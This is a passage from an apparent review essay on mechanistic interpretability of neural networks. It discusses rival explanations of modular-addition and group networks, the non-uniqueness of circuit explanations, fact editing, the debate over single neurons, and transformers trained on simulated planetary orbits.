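Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that similar networks can add in another way. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One, an ordinary transformer, used the clock. In the other, they fixed the proportions in which attention mixes the two numbers. The clock needs products such as cos *A* cos *B*, and a network relies on variable attention to compute them.

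The second network also arranged the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint of the two points:

½(cos *A* + cos *B*) = cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × cos((*A* + *B*)/2),

½(sin *A* + sin *B*) = cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × sin((*A* + *B*)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at angle (*A* + *B*)/2. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, while 1 and 1 give a point at 30°, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock lie on this line, and those of pairs that add up to 3 lie on a line at 45°. The lines divide the disc like a pizza, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. It can do this using absolute values, each of which two neurons can compute: |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

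The two algorithms score a possible answer as follows:

clock: cos(*A* + *B* − *C*);

pizza: |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*).

The extra factor is the same for every possible answer, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. These pairs, which all add up to 2, show how it changes the right answer's lead.

| Pair | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
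|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails for 4 and 10 because they are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the networks. When they kept only one circle in the second network, its accuracy dropped to 33%, and it failed completely for particular differences between the two numbers. The ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the second network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. Anyone who had tried only the clock formula might have taken 75% as moderate support for it. They also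 nudged each of the two input points. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the points matters, so nudging either one has the same effect. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the second network scored 0.99 and the ordinary transformer 0.33.

This refuted the natural assumption that networks with the same skill and the same circles would all work the same way, but not what Nanda and colleagues had found in their own network, which had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

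The description "this network adds modulo 59" fits the network's answers on the training pairs and predicts its answers on new ones, and researchers can check all 3,481 pairs. But it doesn't predict what happens when someone removes all but one circle. To predict that, researchers needed to know which algorithm the network used.

Researchers may yet reconcile the accounts at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work that found different circuits and different numbers of frequencies, then proposes a single, more abstract algorithm for modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the trigonometry also appears in an image generator that answers sums with pictures.

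### Three accounts of rearranging five objects

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. If *x* and *y* are two rearrangements, let *x*⋆*y* mean doing *y* and then *x*. The network has to predict which of the 120 rearrangements *x*⋆*y* is.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues gave the first account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using representations. A representation assigns each operation a matrix, so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations:

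ρ(*x*) ρ(*y*) = ρ(*x*⋆*y*).

A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. In their account, the network uses an irreducible representation ρ to turn *x* and *y* into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*x*⋆*y*⋆*z*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ undoes *z*. For the right answer, this matrix leaves everything in place, so its trace is as large as possible. On a clock the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle φ has trace 2 cos φ, so this is the clock algorithm extended to other groups.

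The evidence was that each neuron's weights were combinations of the entries of a single irreducible representation. But the account did not explain how neurons, which only add their weighted inputs and set negative sums to zero, could multiply matrices.

In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and explained it with cosets instead. A subgroup is a group contained in a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave object 1 where it is. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 4.

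A neuron can detect whether *x*⋆*y* moves object 1 to place 2. Its input from *y* depends only on where *y* moves object 1, and its input from *x* depends only on what *x* moves to place 2. If *y* moves object 1 to place 4, and *x* moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2, the two inputs cancel and the neuron stays at zero. If *x* instead moves the object from a different place to place 2, the neuron can become active, and it then raises the score of every answer that does not move object 1 to place 2. With enough such neurons, only the right answer gets every increase.

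Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both accounts had missed. They called it a ρ-set, meaning a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation swap among themselves. For rearrangements of four objects, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, it is five evenly spaced unit vectors in four dimensions, any two of which have a dot product of −¼.

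In their account, the network adds up several circuits of the form

score(*z*) = −Σ [*b* · ρ(*x*⁻¹⋆*z*⋆*y*⁻¹) *b*′] × max(0, *a* · (*b* − *b*′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs *b*, *b*′ from the set and *a* is a fixed vector. If *z* is right, *x*⁻¹⋆*z*⋆*y*⁻¹ does nothing, and the bracket is just *b* · *b*′. The pairs with *b* = *b*′ drop out because the second factor is zero. For all the others the bracket is −¼, the lowest it can be, and the minus sign in front turns this into the highest possible score. If *z* is wrong, the matrix moves some *b*′ onto a different *b*, the bracket for that pair rises to 1, and the score falls.

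This account explains why the earlier ones both seemed right. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input follows the ρ-set pattern exactly when it fits both the representation account and the coset account. Each earlier account correctly described individual neurons but didn't explain how they combine. The new account also explains why networks learn one representation of S₅ far more often than another that also uses four-by-four matrices. The smallest ρ-sets have five vectors for the first and ten for the second, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

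### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement to compare the accounts. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed explanation and return a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false.

Each program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this possible error, the real network must also be right. A poor explanation leaves a large possible error, so the program can guarantee little about the real network.

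They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Running every pair of inputs took 2.2 seconds per network and gave the true accuracy, which averaged 100%. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. The coset program guaranteed 0% for every network. The representation account gave no useful guarantee either, because it did not explain the multiplication.

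Wu and colleagues found two faults that explain why the ρ-set guarantee failed in many of the networks. In some, the vector *a* varied from pair to pair when it should have been fixed. In others, some of the pairs were missing. The guarantee averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks with neither fault. So even the unifying account covers only about half of a set of networks that all do the same task, and the exceptions were found only because the proof failed on them.

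A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove the coset account false, because the guarantee also depends on how the account is translated into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic. But the intervention experiments that Stander's team offered in support of the account are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network in which the coset account could not be true and got similar results.

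All 100 networks stayed correct in the first two senses, since they gave right answers on both old and new pairs. For about half of them, the high accuracy also follows from an account of their inner workings with a calculated margin of error, much as Newton's theory implies Kepler's laws and the size of their errors. For networks of this size, the calculation saves only a second and a half. It would be more useful for a network with too many possible inputs to run them all.

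### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

People had proposed a few rival explanations each for the addition and group networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead used a computer to list every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They wanted to know whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the criteria single one out.

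Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example

(A or B) and not (A and B),

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

One of the two usual ways to explain a network is to search for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then interpret each neuron in it. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible part and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in all.

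Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. They test each match with interchange interventions, checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms but found 159 matches that scored perfectly on every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

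Some of these counts exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second "neither", and in the other half it is the reverse. Both readings work because each neuron's activation is high, middling or low, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. Setting the cutoff between 0 and 1 below the middle level gives "not both", and setting it above gives "neither". The neuron is doing something closer to counting, which a logic gate can't express. Other interpretations differ only in a gate's output for a combination of inputs that never occurs.

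The circuit test is also weak, because the whole network may not rely on a part that can compute XOR on its own. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point and suggest stricter criteria: an explanation should account for every state of the network, and should leave out a component only after showing that it has no effect. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would help, because doing so didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

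Defenders can also reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts what the network does and lets people control it. They can ask for several independent kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do, or point out that physicists accept both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities and make the same predictions. Or they can argue that large networks trained on varied data allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think anyone who relies on it should show why the problem would disappear. A newer proposal, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), avoids part of the difficulty by testing whether two networks share an explanation without first working out what it is.

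The XOR result casts more doubt on mechanistic explanations than the pizza result did. Zhong and colleagues could tell two algorithms apart by intervening. In the XOR case, incompatible accounts all gave the right output for every input and predicted every intervention in the test, so they satisfied the third meaning as well as the first two.

### Editing a fact without knowing where it is

Researchers can look for where a language model stores a particular fact, even though the model is too large for anyone to list its circuits. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for this called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", added noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer predicted "Paris", and then restored the original activations one place at a time. If restoring a layer brought "Paris" back, they took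 that layer to be important for recalling the fact. The strongest effects were in MLP layers around the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject.

They then changed such facts with an editing method called ROME. Suppose that the subject produces the activations *k* at the entrance to some weight matrix *W*, and that an output *v* would make the model answer "Rome". In its simplest form, the edit is

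*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*).

The new matrix maps *k* to exactly *v* and gives the same output as before for any input perpendicular to *k*. (The actual method adjusts this formula to better protect other facts.) The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing should succeed more often in layers with a strong tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.006, and it was near zero at most of the layers they edited. Tracing had led Meng's team to edit at the last token of the subject, and that choice did affect success. But measuring the tracing effect at that token gave the same result, as did testing a second collection of facts.

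This may be because the formula works in any layer where the subject produces a recognisable *k* and later layers respond to *v*, whether or not that layer held the fact before. An edit can therefore override a fact without removing it from where it is stored.

This shows that the results of one kind of intervention, restoring activations, didn't predict the results of another, changing weights. Tracing may still be right about where information passes through the network. The rule about interventions, that an edit of this form changes the answer, held up. It met the third meaning of "stays correct", but the explanation of why the edit worked lost its main support.

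Two later studies from Anthropic make it look even less likely that a fact is stored in a single place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that the old fact is gone, and the model may still give it when the question is worded differently.

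### The return to single neurons

Shone and Dunlap's finding that individual neurons represent recognisable things would have surprised most researchers a year earlier. Researchers had already found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known one, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread over many neurons.

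Anthropic (2023) therefore concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The company and others turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers hoped that each item would stand for one concept.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence, including some he had helped find at OpenAI. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer recovers it, and that he knows of no other published example. According to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026), the neuron for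 cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

Almost nobody could interpret the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes this to the network's design. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, changing the design without adding neurons shouldn't have made such a difference.

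Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and a looser idea of "one job" each explain some of the change. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", and Cammarata counts this as natural growth. He warns that the percentages depend on such judgments.

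Shone and Dunlap's evidence is less open to that objection, because they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a password-cracking tool and to a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks mixed only when judged by its inputs. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

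Other papers from 2026 reported similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations using MLP neurons need no more components than explanations using sparse-autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of a model that were in use, and the loss rose by 2.9%.

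That figure came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So an explanation of a single prediction in a large model would still have a great many parts.

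The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because labelling neurons is only part of explaining a network. In the S₅ networks, researchers had two correct descriptions of every neuron but could not use them to guarantee any level of accuracy until they knew how the neurons combined.

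The dispute does not affect the descriptions of what these networks do on old and new inputs, or the success of some interventions. Researchers have steered models with features from sparse autoencoders, and Shone and Dunlap could steer them about as well with single neurons as with trained methods. The dispute does weaken the claim that a sparse autoencoder recovers units that are not visible in the network's individual neurons.

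Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overlapping features explain scaling laws. Their explanation also depends on superposition, but perhaps not on superposition in the neurons, which is the part in question. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlap only in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. If she is right, Liu's argument could still hold, since it concerns the width of the residual stream. The work on addition and groups does not depend on superposition. In Nanda's network, 433 of the 512 neurons each followed a single frequency, and in the S₅ networks each neuron used a single representation.

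## Transformers trained on planetary orbits, 2025–2026

A network can predict a planet's next position in at least two ways. It can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it, roughly as Kepler did, or it can work out the star's pull and apply Newton's laws of motion. Two teams trained transformers on simulated orbits to find out which method the networks learn. The first team found no sign of Newton's law. The second team could make a network learn either method by changing how many past positions it received.

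### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its tokens were positions instead of pieces of text, and its attention layers could draw on all earlier positions up to a limit called the context length. The team divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units, into 7,000 bins about 2.1 million km wide. They trained the network to predict which bins a planet would be in next.

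Each system had one star, of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and up to ten planets. The orbits' eccentricities averaged about 0.22, more than twice that of Mars. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. The planets did not pull on one another, and the team calculated their positions from Kepler's equation, so Kepler's laws held exactly in every system, with a different constant in the third law for each star. The network also had an easier task than Kepler, because it received distances as well as directions, both measured from the star instead of from a moving Earth.

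The model's predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would stay put. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had also learned the quantities that Newton's theory uses. They examined its inductive bias, meaning what a learner tends to assume where its data leave the answer open. If the network represents orbits using those quantities, it should be able to learn new tasks that depend on them from a few examples.

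In Newton's theory, the state of one planet and its star consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. The team invented 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task, continuing its training on the new examples. Then they gave all 100 copies the same new orbits.

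The copies had learned different tasks, so the team did not score their answers as right or wrong. For two orbits *x* and *y*, they measured how alike the answers were across tasks:

similarity(*x*, *y*) = −average over tasks of [answer(*x*) − answer(*y*)]².

They also calculated this for a simple model that received the six numbers directly. If the network works from the state, it should give similar answers for the same pairs of orbits as this model does, but it did not. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

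### Five formulas for gravity

In a second test, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it got most of the others badly wrong. The team then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search could combine distance and the two masses using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. The team ran it five times, each time on a different sample of the predictions.

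Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ is the planet's mass and *m*₂ the star's. The search found these instead:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp *m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Their values lie between 0.54 and 1, whereas differences in distance alone make the true force vary by a factor of almost 20,000 between the smallest and largest simulated orbits. In the first formula, a heavier star pulls less strongly. The second is nearly constant if the masses are in solar units, since no planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

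Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. The five samples were random draws from one set of predictions by one fine-tuned network, and a network doesn't change its rule between draws. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions, so the search fitted accidental features of each sample. The test is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law, because the same search found the correct formula all five times when the predictions came from a model that received the true state.

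Another difficulty is that a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. The team partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. For these pairs, the positions determine both masses, because the lighter body swings more widely and Kepler's third law gives their total mass. The probe's results were about as poor as before, and the formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which at least weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

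### What fine-tuning does to the network

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the fine-tuning probe might measure how the network adapts rather than what it had already learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the force test in two ways. They fine-tuned one copy of an orbit-trained transformer. They left the weights of another copy unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations chosen to match the force as closely as possible.

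On 50 test sets, the linear probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, and the fine-tuned network's at 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already carried out part of the force calculation. Fine-tuning mostly altered the deeper layers, weakening their record of the planet's speed and distance but not of the masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned more than it had. When Internò and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had failed to learn a simulated supernova, the correlation with the explosion's energy rose from 0.21 to 0.71. Because fine-tuning can mislead in either direction, a fine-tuned network is poor evidence about the original one.

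But their version of the force test may exaggerate the damage. They list a learning rate five times the one Vafa and colleagues settled on, and their fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass. A correlation of 0.91 also does not amount to Newton's law. The linear probe was typically off by about 25%, and the formula they fitted to its output adds a leftover term to 1/*r*², whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by the masses.

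Vafa and colleagues had argued against relying on linear probes, because many quantities may be readable from a network's activations and a probe doesn't show which ones the network uses. They chose fine-tuning because people mostly use such networks by adapting them to new tasks. The two results are therefore compatible. The activations contained rough information about the force, but the network made little use of it when learning a new task.

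Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, though, it tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart. Similarly, a network that only has to predict positions on an ellipse doesn't need to represent a force.

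### Three changes to the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to the design of the network and its training. (Ziming Liu, the first author, is not the Yizhou Liu who worked on scaling laws.) They made three changes, each building in a general assumption about space or time but not the law of gravity.

The first was spatial smoothness. When a network receives positions as numbered bins, each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that a linear probe of these lists recovered only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. In smaller experiments on a sine wave, with *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the unrecovered share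 was about

0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15,

so doubling the number of bins takes 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. They avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

They call a poor map a deal breaker for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. But the network with the 86% map predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have encoded precise information about them in some less tidy form.

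The second change was meant to keep long forecasts stable. In these forecasts, a network takes its own predictions as input, and when positions were given as ordinary numbers, small errors grew until planets fell into the star or flew off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions in training but still had the network predict the true next position, so it learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it beat the best version with bins at every size of training set. Without noise it could do worse, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

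These two changes gave accurate forecasts, but the networks' activations still matched forces only roughly. The third change shortened the context. Newton's laws predict a planet's motion from only its current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to work out both. Liu and colleagues compared contexts of 2 and 100 positions, using linear probes for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives the share of variation in each quantity that the best probe recovered from any layer.

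| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (strength and both components) | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Ellipse (both semi-axes, eccentricity and orientation) | about 90% | 99.8% |

The paper calls the network with the shorter context Newtonian and the one with the longer context Keplerian. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Forecasts became more accurate as the context grew, so the Keplerian network predicted better than the Newtonian one.

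### Why the context length matters

A short calculation shows why two positions push a network towards forces. In these simulations the star always had the same mass, in units that make the planet's acceleration 1/*r*² towards the star. With a time Δ*t* between positions,

*x*(next) ≈ 2*x*(now) − *x*(before) − Δ*t*² × *x*(now)/*r*³,

and the same holds for *y*. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the star. Liu and colleagues used Δ*t* = 0.2. On a circular orbit of radius 1, the formula bends the path inwards by 0.0400 per step, and the exact figure is 0.0399. A network that receives only two positions has little else to compute.

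With more positions, an ellipse becomes a practical alternative. If the star is at the origin, every point on the orbit satisfies

*r* = *l* − *A*ₓ*x* − *A*ᵧ*y*,

where *l* = *a*(1 − *e*²) and the arrow (*A*ₓ, *A*ᵧ) points towards perihelion and has length *e*. Three past positions are enough to find the three unknowns, and a hundred let the errors average out. The Newtonian method has no such protection. If one of its two positions is off by 0.01, the implied speed is off by 0.05, because the positions are only 0.2 time units apart.

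The calculation also makes the 99.9% less impressive. Rearranged, it gives each component of the force as a weighted sum of three positions: the two inputs and the prediction. A linear probe that can read those positions accurately from the activations can therefore read the components too, however the network made its prediction. The strength of the force is better evidence, because it is not a weighted sum of positions.

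It is unclear whether the Keplerian network uses the ellipse that the probes found. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained small networks to predict the next state of various physical systems. They then tested whether the predictions depended on quantities that a linear probe could read, by swapping in each quantity's value from another run (an interchange intervention). For a planet-like body under a central force, the probe recovered 99% of the variation in angular momentum, but after the swap the predictions barely tracked the new value (a correlation of 0.02). For energy in a Kepler orbit, the figures were 80% and −0.02.

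These networks received position and velocity directly, so they did not need angular momentum or energy. A network might also store a quantity in several places, in which case replacing one copy would understate how much the network uses it. Liao and Cao did not test Liu's networks, and Liu and colleagues used only linear probes. A direct test would replace one orbit's values of *A*ₓ and *A*ᵧ with another's and check whether the predicted positions move to the other ellipse. Liu's probes also covered only the ellipse, Kepler's first law. The network must also time the planet's motion somehow, but nobody has shown that it uses the area rule.

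### Training on the area rule

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems, with positions divided into bins. Their study came closer to the area rule because they trained some networks to also output the planet's angular momentum. Angular momentum is proportional to the area the planet sweeps out per unit of time, so it stays constant when the area rule holds. The networks did not use this extra output when forecasting.

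The extra task still improved the forecasts. Over five training runs, the average squared error fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units, and the network with the extra task had the lower error in all five comparisons. The reason is less clear, because it had the lower error in only three of five comparisons with networks that had to output a quantity that is not conserved.

In another comparison, the network with better forecasts followed Kepler's second law less closely. Christou and colleagues added a component that computes how bodies move relative to one another. In three runs it cut the average error from 0.20 to 0.06, but the drift in angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61 on their scale. Some of the drift may be jitter, since they had to estimate speeds from differences between predicted positions. Even so, the accuracy of these forecasts did not show how well a network had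 learned the law.

### A correct model with a limited range

*Harvard and MIT Study*, The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary on the first experiment, says that correct predictions without Newton's laws would be powerful evidence against the idea that today's AI models can understand the world. Liu and colleagues describe their Keplerian network as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* presents the Newtonian model as the true one.

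This undervalues the Keplerian network. Kepler's laws hold for every orbit in these simulations, and a network that recovers the ellipse of an orbit outside its training data does more than memorise. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a hypothetical inventor who presents Kepler's patron, Emperor Rudolf II, with a mechanical neural network trained on observations of Mars. It accepts that such a machine could learn the ellipse approximately if its design assumed that planets move around the Sun on simple paths, an assumption Kepler also had to make.

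The two methods give different predictions when something new acts on the planet, such as a second star. An ellipse fitted to the old path would be wrong, whereas Newton's laws would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it. Their Newtonian network has no input for a second star, and it learned the pull of only one star, at distances between 0.1 and 3.6 units.

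If the star were twice as heavy, that network would presumably apply half the correct force, because inferring the star's mass takes a third position, which shows how sharply the path bends. A network with a longer context could in principle infer both the shape and the pace of the new orbit from past positions. The stars in Vafa's simulations differed in mass by up to a factor of ten, so a context of two positions would not have been enough. In the sequences with six-month gaps, a planet at 0.3 astronomical units from a star like the Sun completes three orbits between recorded positions. The force at the last recorded position then gives almost no help in predicting the next one, but the ellipse and the period are still useful.

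## Whether a description of a network can be trusted without its mechanism, 2025–2026

Whether the Keplerian or the Newtonian network is better depends on the intended use. People who disagree about whether neural networks need mechanistic explanations often have different uses in mind, and they don't all mean the same thing by "explanation".

### Is a short description an explanation?

Rowan and Doostan don't think a description of a network can be trusted without its mechanism. They looked at sixteen papers on programs that search data for equations. By their count, all sixteen treated short equations as interpretable, but only two also required the terms to have a physical meaning.

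One of their counterexamples concerns a substance in a moving fluid. Suppose a program finds this equation for its concentration *c* at position *x* and time *t*:

∂*c*/∂*t* = −λ₁ ∂*c*/∂*x* + λ₂ ∂²*c*/∂*x*² + λ₃*c* − λ₄ |∂*c*/∂*x*| *c*.

A physicist would recognise the λ₁ term as the flow carrying the substance along, the λ₂ term as the substance spreading out, and the λ₃ term as a chemical reaction, but nobody would recognise the λ₄ term. Even if the equation predicted new measurements well, Rowan and Doostan wouldn't call it interpretable until someone derived that term. They accept a much longer formula, with eleven fitted constants, for the energy stored in a deformed material, because engineers know what the formula is for. They would accept a neural network in its place for the same reason.

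By this standard, Kepler's laws were uninterpretable until Newton derived them. Rowan and Doostan think it was still valuable that the laws were short, because people can hope to derive a short equation from physical principles but have little hope of deriving a deep network.

Rowan and Doostan's standard measures how well a formula connects with accepted theory, not how reliable it is. Balmer's formula worked for 28 years without a derivation, and became no more accurate when Bohr derived it from orbits that don't exist. They would probably agree that connection to theory doesn't ensure reliability, since they hold that no formula, long or short, is guaranteed to hold in new cases. They also accept the odd consequence that the most basic laws are never interpretable under their definition, because nothing more basic exists to derive them from.

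*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* gives Kepler more credit. On this account, a person or machine understands a property of some system to the extent that

1. they have an adequate internal model of the system;
2. the model tracks the property without just memorising it;
3. fixed rules connect the model's terms to the real system;
4. they can derive the property from the model.

Understanding comes in degrees, and Kepler had more of it than Brahe but less than Newton. Gauss went further still by deriving the inverse-square law from a field that spreads evenly in all directions, over an area that grows as *r*². This account of understanding deliberately leaves out causal mechanisms, so the magnetic fibres don't count against Kepler.

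The two papers agree about what Kepler could do and disagree mainly about what to call it. The second condition in the list above is harder to meet than it looks, because a model can compress the data with a regularity that won't last. The paper mentions an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones, so the description "This network returns its input" was short and fitted the training data but was wrong for half of all whole numbers.

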